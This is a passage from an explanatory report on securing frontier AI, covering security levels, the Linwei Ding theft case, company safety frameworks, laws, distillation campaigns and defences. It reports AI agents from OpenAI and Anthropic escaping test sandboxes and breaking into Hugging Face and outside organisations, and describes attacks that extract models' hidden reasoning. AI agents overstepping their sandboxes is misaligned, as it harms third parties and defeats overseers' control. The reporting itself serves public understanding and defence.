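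They think many AI developers may already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, and compare ISL3 with what security-conscious defence contractors do. Companies would probably need government help for the two highest levels. Secure buildings and staff clearances can take years to arrange, so a company that might need them has to start before it knows whether it will.

### What the measures cost

Compartmentalization limits what one spy or careless employee can give away, but research often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams. A company with ten compartments has 45 pairs of teams that might need to exchange something. At ISL4, every exchange of the most sensitive material needs two approvers and someone to write a safe summary. At ISL5, people in the most secret compartments can belong to only one, and may have to wait before moving to another. Because the failure of an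 experiment can be a valuable secret, other teams may never hear of it and may pay to run the same experiment again.

Restrictions on code and chat get stricter at each level. At ISL2, staff may not send sensitive insights through personal email or messaging apps. At ISL3, the company also controls screenshots and copying, bans personal devices from AI research and allows portable drives only as monitored exceptions. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that send code to another company. A large developer can run its own assistant instead, but a small one may lose a useful tool. Compartments also limit which code an internal assistant can use, so it will be less helpful to a programmer who needs code from several of them.

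Vetting has its greatest effect on recruitment. ISL3 requires background checks for sensitive jobs. At ISL4, people with access to the most sensitive insights also have to disclose relationships that someone could use to coerce them, and a security team may examine their travel, meetings and messages. ISL5 restricts access to people cleared by a single country and may require them to live on or near the site. Because AI companies recruit worldwide, the clearance rule would exclude many applicants and some existing staff. Some people who qualify might still prefer an employer that doesn't read their messages. The checks also would not catch every spy, as British authorities had cleared the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs before he went to Los Alamos.

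Exit rules cost much less and achieve less. A company can cut off a departing researcher's accounts, recover equipment and explain which secrets the confidentiality agreement covers. But it can't remove what the researcher remembers, and the researcher may not know which parts are secret. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. A company there could pay people to wait before taking another job, but it would have to outbid its rivals.

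Limiting publication closes off one of the easiest ways to learn an insight. At ISL4, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles before they can reveal anything sensitive. Publication limits also mean that the company loses outside criticism and its researchers have less work to show future employers. MIRI expected its secrecy to make recruitment harder, and a company that competes for well-known scientists could have the same problem.

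The specialists largely agreed about the two lowest levels. Some from computer security doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, but most from intelligence thought they were essential against foreign states. Those who wanted strict rules and those who emphasised the expense generally agreed that security was needed and that strict rules would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the expense.

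Strict rules preserve a company's lead only if they delay rivals more than they slow the company's own research. If the rules slow its research by a fifth, the company loses 3.6 months of progress over 18 months, so they have to delay rivals by more than 3.6 months. That is plausible for a technique that rivals would otherwise take years to find, but not for one they would find within weeks. The one-fifth figure is only an illustration, and the study did not measure how much research would slow.

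### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI know-how without any of the methods of a foreign intelligence service. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models.

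While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which his company said that it had experience with Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China, an intern used his identification card so that he would seem to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

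At Ding's trial in January 2026, his lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

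The other seven convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while Ding asked for home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what Ding had done. NDTV Profit reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000. He is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

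If a crude theft can go on for almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies, a careful one could presumably do better. Exit checks would have come too late, because Ding started copying files about 19 months before he left. The ISL3 measures would have been the most likely to catch him. They include software that detects sensitive files leaving the network and employees suddenly copying more than usual. Even these might have missed him, because he was sending the files to Google's own cloud service. None of these measures would have detected the theft if he had only memorized the main ideas.

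Prosecution is also a weak substitute for security. Ding copied files that could be used as evidence in court, but a researcher who remembers an idea and takes it to a new employer may leave no evidence. The first charges came in March 2024, nearly two years after the copying began, and by then a rival could have used much of what he took.

### Can anyone contain an idea?

Sceptics argue that all these measures can only delay the spread of research ideas, because many people need to know them and those people change jobs. Rivals may also discover the same idea themselves or infer it from a product. Theft is not needed to explain how quickly DeepSeek followed OpenAI with a reasoning model.

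The opposing argument is that an idea is only a small part of what a developer needs. A complete training system also depends on habits and judgements that its engineers have never written down. Many techniques that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones work takes a great many chips. Even with the designs that Fuchs passed on, the Soviet Union needed about four years to test a bomb, partly because it first had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium.

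Chips play a similar part in AI, so there is good reason to doubt that a criminal gang or a small state could do much with a stolen training method. The argument is much weaker for a leading Chinese or American developer, which already has chips and skilled engineers. Such a developer may only need to learn which of several promising ideas works at full scale, and a few words could save it months of experiments. Insights that improve a finished model take the least computing power to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that small teams could use them to make public models more capable, so a shortage of chips offers less protection against this use.

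Unwritten skill protects a company only while the employees who have it stay. The more a technique depends on experience, the more a rival gains from hiring the person who developed it rather than stealing documents. Hiring is usually legal, and security staff can do little about it. Better AI coding tools may also reduce how much experience a thief needs.

Secrecy can therefore delay the spread of most insights but probably can't prevent it, though the delay may still be worthwhile. At the eight-month rate, keeping a body of insights secret for another six months preserves an advantage of about 1.7 times in computation. ISL2 costs so little that almost any developer can justify it, and ISL3 is reasonable for a company with secrets that insiders could sell. The strictest levels make sense only for insights that few people need, that outsiders can't observe and that rivals are unlikely to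 find soon. A subtle training trick that leaves no trace in the finished model might qualify, but the general idea of a reasoning model would not, because a company reveals it by selling one.

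## Who requires this security and who has achieved it

RAND (2024) offered its five security levels as guidelines, so how well a company guards its weights depends on what it has promised, what the law requires and how much it is willing to spend.

### What the companies have promised

Most of the promises are conditional. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the principle behind the company's first policy, of September 2023, was that Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights, if a model became capable enough, for example at biology that could help someone make a weapon. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of conditional commitments in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies.

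Anthropic originally went further, promising to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with two lists, one of measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do, and one of measures it thinks the whole industry should take but that Anthropic won't promise to take alone.

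Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) sets out the security the company applies to its own models and the security it recommends for the industry, and the two diverge as models become more dangerous. A model that could help someone with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons gets the company's own "ASL-3" protections. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, Anthropic applies protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but recommends that the industry protect such a model to roughly SL4. It recommends the same level for a model that could replace all its researchers, along with controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive from using the model to cause a catastrophe.

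ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from the attackers ASL-3 must stop. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using the model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the safeguards) than through theft. This argument is reasonable for novices, but it doesn't address a foreign government that bribes an engineer to get the model for itself.

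The ASL-3 plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 include several measures that RAND recommends. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, with a colleague's approval, and researchers would have tools that did not expose the weights directly. The company also planned to install decoys, including fake model weights, to reveal an intruder who touched them.

Google DeepMind refers to RAND's scale more directly. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article on the company's April 2026 update, models that reach a critical level of ability to assist misuse now call for "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. But the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) itself lets the company accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to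 similar models.

OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field, and also during development for a "Critical" model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed out that the company had not specified what the Critical safeguards would be. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a Critical rating to a model built to find and exploit software flaws. The company had been preparing a new version of its framework since at least August.

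OpenAI (2026) still calls this policy the foundation of its approach, but has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws. The framework lists encryption of weights in storage and in transit, approval by several people, staff screening and outside security tests. Its security section doesn't name a RAND level. The measures resemble parts of SL3, but the list doesn't include encryption while the model is running, which RAND expects at SL4.

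Meta and xAI made shorter promises in 2025. Meta said it would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it from hackers. For a critical-risk model, it would stop development, limit access to a few experts, and prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed to protect its models, whatever their abilities, from motivated thieves who did not work for a state.

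| Company | Trigger | Security promised | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantial help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Near SL3, but with weaker coverage of insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Critical ability to assist misuse | "Security Level 2+", or a level that matches similar models | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| OpenAI | High ability before release; Critical ability during development | Encryption, shared approval, staff screening, outside tests | None named; parts of SL3 |
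| Meta, 2025 | High or critical risk | A small group with access, protection from hackers | None named |
| xAI, 2025 | None | Enough to stop a motivated non-state thief | The aim of SL3 |

None of the five promised on its own to stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, which is the purpose of SL4.

### How firm the promises are

The most detailed comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The paper scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored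 54%.

Stelling and colleagues counted protection against theft under "risk treatment", together with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, slightly better than for the policies as a whole. Scores were often low because companies said that they "may consider" a measure or would act "as appropriate", so an outsider could not tell whether they had kept their word. Several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, which the researchers warned could let standards slip across the industry. Google DeepMind's option of matching other developers' security has the same weakness.

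The scores predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it has written. For example, OpenAI's May 2026 framework said that the company ran models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default, but in July its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

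### What the law demands

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must consider outside criminals and insiders. OpenAI's list of security measures closely follows the code's headings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act.

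The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the Act nor the code sets a RAND level, so regulators will have to decide case by case what "adequate" means.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices they use to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and that it is unclear what would count as a violation. That is little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computers. The law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little,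 because a vague framework is harder to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general will enforce it. Legislators amended it to bring it close to California's law, so it too relies mainly on frameworks that the companies write. This reliance gives the companies unusual influence over their own regulation. GovAI points out that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for all three laws.

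### What OpenAI and Anthropic have achieved

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to the Reuters summary in Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

The rating is plausible because it is close to what the two companies say they are aiming for. It would be an improvement on May 2024, when RAND found that few developers had taken steps such as storing all copies of the weights centrally or setting up insider-threat programmes. RAND thought companies could take those steps within a year. But two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a rating that depends on hundreds of details.

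If the report is right, neither company could probably stop a leading state, even in an ordinary operation. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters mostly for defending against criminals and insiders. RAND estimates that a company can introduce the SL3 controls in six to 12 months, which suggests that either company could close a small gap during 2027.

Going beyond SL3 will take longer. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals updated in October 2026, sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a "major hardening" of the company's internal systems. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of the planned improvements by then, but withholds the details to avoid helping attackers. It also says in the roadmap that AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic could therefore spend several months with a model for which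 it recommends SL4 before it finishes this work.

Anthropic has also built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security. Engineers ran real workloads in isolated environments to find out how much productivity they would lose, but they did not add matching physical security. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, which is much easier than isolating the research.

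### The record of thefts

The second *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Reuters summary from a year later warns about state-sponsored hackers but mentions no theft. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND counted were somewhat different from theft, because someone passed on copies that the companies had already given to outsiders.

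This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a state that had stolen a model would want to use it quietly, and a company may fail to notice an intrusion, even one that its own software caused. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations as early as April 2026, during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic discovered this only in July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them."

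A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after a hacker entered its messaging systems in 2023. The law only partly prevents this. California requires companies to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft results in death or injury. Companies that have signed the European code must report a theft to the AI Office within days, but the public may never see the report.

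A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that before looking at the record, someone thinks it equally likely that a theft has or has not happened. Suppose also that if there had been a theft, the public would have had a 20% chance of hearing about it by now. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimated probability of a theft only from 50% to about 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

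If the chance of hearing about it were 80%, the estimate would fall to about 17%. These figures are only illustrative, but a theft by a state is probably closer to the first case.

### Why a company won't pay for it alone

Companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights, since a rival with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. People who favour light regulation often argue that these reasons are enough to keep the weights secure. Arnold (2025) disagrees in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, pointing out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months.

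Arnold is right about the highest levels, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. Suppose better security would cost a company $500 million and make a theft ten percentage points less likely. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the security would save it only $200 million on average, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. If the theft would also do $50 billion of damage to everyone else, the same security would be worth $5.2 billion to society.

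Competition makes the problem worse because money and engineers that go into security can't go into research, and the strictest measures slow researchers down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a small example from August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it tightened its controls. OpenAI was trying to contain its own agents rather than keep out thieves, but some measures, such as limits on network access, help with both. The pause shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay, though OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked another company.

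A company that accepts such delays alone may also achieve little for anyone else. If three companies have equally capable models and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one loses them is about 66%. If one company makes its weights perfectly secure, that chance falls only to 51%. If all three reduce their own risk to 5%, it falls to 14%. Google DeepMind says in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

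Anthropic gave a similar reason for giving up its promise to pause. If careful developers stopped while others went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Some of its promises now depend on what its competitors do. If it has a model that can automate AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay work until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

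These promises should raise standards, whereas matching other developers could let them fall. But the promises are hard to apply to security, because each company hides the details of its defences from attackers and therefore from competitors too. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions are met.

Extreme security is especially hard to promise in advance. Nobody knows exactly when a model will need it, what it will cost or which measures will work by then. Anthropic has stopped writing lists of required controls for future models because it found them too rigid. Timing is an even bigger obstacle. The SL5 Task Force hopes companies can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while Anthropic thinks AI might automate research in early 2027. Promising less is safer for a company, because if it had promised SL5 for a model that could automate research, it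 might have to stop for a year or more or break its promise.

### What a government could change

A government could require the same security from every developer, so that careful developers would not fall behind domestic rivals. It could also pay for some of the work, on the grounds that most of the benefit goes to the public. Arnold wants the United States to treat AI labs as strategic national assets instead of ordinary technology companies. Although he has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, he thinks that requiring companies to disclose their safety plans, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in 2025, would not keep out spies.

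Public money alone would not be enough, because companies also need the government's help with vetting and its intelligence about planned attacks. A partnership could provide both without transferring the weights to the government, though it would give security agencies more influence over who works at the companies and how they work.

The main objection is that strict rules in one country would help its foreign rivals. The size of this effect depends on how much the rules slow research. If they slowed American research by a fifth, rivals would need two and a half years to close a six-month American lead. This assumes that rivals gain nothing from theft at present. If they do, better security would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

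## Copying a model through ordinary use

A company that locks its model's weights in a guarded building can still have much of the model's ability copied, because anyone who can question the model can collect its answers and train another model on them. AI developers call this distillation. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent it. A limit of 1 megabit a second would make copying the weights take about three months, but it would let out ten billion tokens of answers, or roughly 7.5 billion English words, in about four days. The company also can't simply block the answers, because it sells them.

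### From answers to a new model

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. The copier usually starts with a student that already handles language well. The copier writes many questions in the areas where the student is weak, sends them to the teacher and discards the wrong or repetitive answers. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights so that its answers become more like the teacher's. Finally, the copier tests the student on new questions, because a good score on the old ones might only show that the student had memorised the answers.

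The method also works on a small scale. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, an account of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a smaller OpenAI model to help turn them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on those examples.

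CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, explains that copiers use the teacher model to clean training data and grade the student model's attempts, as well as to answer questions. Grading is valuable when success is hard to judge, for example when the student has to rewrite a large program in another programming language without breaking anything.

The student gains skills in the areas the copier chose but doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it may remain weak in areas the questions didn't cover. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards, because the copier can leave refusals out of the training data. Stolen weights come with the refusals already trained into them. The teacher's refusals make a dangerous skill harder to copy directly, because the copier gets no examples of it. However, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published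 in November 2026, warns that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work may learn skills that are also useful for attacks.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

When a reasoning model repairs a program, its answer may be a single corrected line. The steps it writes out first show which explanations for the bug it considered, how it tested them and why it rejected most of them. A student model trained on those steps can learn a method that would be hard to infer from the corrected line. Many developers therefore hide the steps or show customers only a summary.

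To test how much hiding a model's reasoning protects it from copying, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. One copy was given the exact reasoning, and the other was given what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy given the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only when the students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other copy did better with less. The experiment supports hiding the reasoning, but the benefit is less consistent than the companies' concern might suggest.

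### What $200,000 buys

Suppose a copier collects ten billion tokens of answers at a price of $20 per million:

10,000,000,000 × ($20 / 1,000,000) = $200,000

CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run, which produces one of the world's most capable models, at hundreds of millions of dollars. It cites an Epoch AI projection that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. The answers therefore cost roughly a thousandth as much as such a run, or less.

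But the cost of the training run covers turning random weights into a complete model, while the $200,000 buys only text. The copier still needs a student model, chips to train it, and engineers to design the questions and find out which answers help. An open-weight student is free to download, but someone else paid to train it. When the teacher's owner releases a better model, the copier has to collect new answers to keep up.

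A closer comparison is the cost of paying people to write the same material. Ten billion tokens is about 7.5 billion words, which would take specialists 15 million hours to write at 500 words of worked solutions an hour each. A copier could do without much of this material, but the saving would still be enormous.

Real campaigns have been larger than this example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which would cost $3 million to $8 million at $20 per million tokens.

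### The American warning and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

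| Company | American models it allegedly copied from | Skills it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, writing, legal work, agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, including Fable 5; Gemini, GPT and Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
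| StepFun | Claude and GPT | Coding, agent tasks |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Most of the evidence is about how the accounts behaved. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it. Many of the requests went through "transfer stations", which resell access to American models and hide the customer's location.

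This is good evidence of organised collection, but it doesn't show how much the student models improved. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS, which favours sanctions, concedes that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used its campaign to train its R1 and V3 models, and they list GPT-5 among the teacher models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

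Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates the difficulty. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Moonshot had denied in July that K3 was a product of distillation. In August, independent researchers gave K3 the opening words of hidden reasoning from American models, and its continuations were often strikingly similar to the originals. But they cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* K3 was far behind the leading American models in the government hacking tests, so if Moonshot did copy Fable 5, its hacking skill did not fully carry over, perhaps because Fable 5 did not answer questions about cybersecurity.

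The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. In a January 2026 programme, the Chinese government encourages distillation in industry but doesn't ask companies to use American models, according to Mediafax.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes it as calling the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique. The ministry accused the United States of double standards, since American companies have said that they distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The longer text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* includes the ministry's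 objection that security agencies were serving private companies, some of which imposed unfair geographic restrictions on their customers. Most of the statement defends distillation in general rather than responding to the details about fake accounts.

### A flaw that exposed hidden reasoning

Hiding the reasoning works only if customers can't recover it. To avoid storing every conversation, OpenAI sends the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with the next request. The customer can't read the copy, but OpenAI's models can. In August 2026 researchers reported getting weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to output the hidden reasoning of stronger ones.

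OpenAI added protections, but these did not cover a feature that condenses long conversations. Xint, a company that searches for security flaws, found that this feature could also be used to make one model reveal another's reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, and that Xint published its findings three days later. Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its work proves that the reasoning was exposed but not that anyone made a useful copy from it.

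Others had already tried to extract reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI connected the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. One of the methods used resembled the one the researchers published in August, so the people behind the campaign had apparently found it independently.

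In November OpenAI reported that automated attackers in its own tests recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests cover only the attacks OpenAI thought to include, and a company can easily overlook one, as Xint's discovery shows.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Account checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts under false names, but copiers can get around them by buying verified accounts from other people. CNAS mentions a reseller that lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. The checks also require honest customers to submit identity documents, and exclude some who don't have any the company accepts.

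Rate limits restrict how much each account can use the model, so copiers use more accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 at once. If that many accounts used ten billion tokens in a month, each would average only about 17,000 a day, which a programmer with an AI assistant could easily use. A limit low enough to stop the copying would make the service useless to many paying customers.

The company therefore has to recognise accounts that are working together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. No single company sees all the requests, because copiers spread them across several developers and cloud services. Sharing information would help, but it raises legal questions about competition and customers' privacy.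 Amazon, for example, promises not to show its cloud customers' questions and answers to the developers whose models it offers.

Detection also produces false alarms, which can outnumber correct detections when copiers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be honest.

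Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning affects everyone, including customers who want to check how the model reached an answer and researchers who look for signs of deception in the reasoning. People can also still copy the final answers.

The most contentious defence is to give suspected copiers worse answers. The agencies suggest shallower reasoning, varied wording or a weaker model, and advise companies not to tell the suspects. Companies can also add random noise to every answer, though this makes the answers somewhat less accurate.

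On 11 June 2026, Anthropic apologised after users learned that it had been secretly limiting Fable 5's answers to people it suspected of trying to copy the model, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Less than three months later, the agencies recommended much the same practice to the whole industry.

Companies have a reason to keep the worse answers secret, because a copier who knows about them will switch accounts. But the agencies say that copiers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer has no reason to run these checks and may rely on a bad answer. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company can do that only if it knows who they are. A researcher mistaken for a copier could publish results that understate what the model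 can do. Openly suspending an account does less harm, because an honest customer can appeal or go elsewhere.

Some of these defences seem to work. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new measures had cut the amount of data that copiers harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. If campaigns as large as those Anthropic reported in February shrank that much, copiers would still get between 1.5 and 40 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training that taught it to imitate good answers.

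### Is distillation theft?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called distillation "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta releases open-weight models, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but so do the companies that want restrictions. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar. AI companies also trained their models on much of the public internet, generally without asking the people who wrote it.

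OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to develop competing models. These terms protect an established company from competition even when the skill being copied is harmless. Several of the skills in the agencies' warning, such as customer service and legal writing, are valuable but hardly dangerous. If governments treated all unauthorised distillation as theft, a small developer could face penalties for learning from answers it had paid for.

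The argument is much weaker as a defence of the campaigns. Opening accounts under false names and disguising where requests come from is deceptive, even if the training method is common. The commercial objection also doesn't address OpenAI's concern that a student model might learn to attack computers or help design a pathogen without the teacher model's safeguards. Governments could act against fraudulent access and the copying of dangerous skills without banning the method. Dangerous skills would be hard to separate from harmless ones in programming, because ordinary coding answers can also make a student model better at hacking.

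## Choosing who may use a restricted model

If a developer cannot separate a model's harmless programming skills from its dangerous ones, it can still choose which customers may use the dangerous ones. Under restricted access, the developer keeps the model's weights private and lets vetted users make requests it would refuse from anyone else. AI companies already do this, mostly in computer security, where people who repair software need much the same skills as people who attack it.

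### From application to approval

The company starts by deciding which abilities to restrict. In June 2026 Anthropic made two products from one model. Fable 5, for general customers, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who fooled them slightly would usually reach only harmless material. But ordinary programmers also have more requests refused, which gives more of them a reason to apply for looser rules.

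The company then sets the conditions for admission and checks who meets them. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for businesses that want fewer refusals in security work, describes the process. The business fills in a form, and the verification firm Persona asks it to prove its identity. OpenAI does its own checks, sets a level of access and specifies which users, accounts and models the approval covers. Individuals also have to prove their identity and, according to OpenAI, need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small sign-in device containing a secret that nobody can copy.

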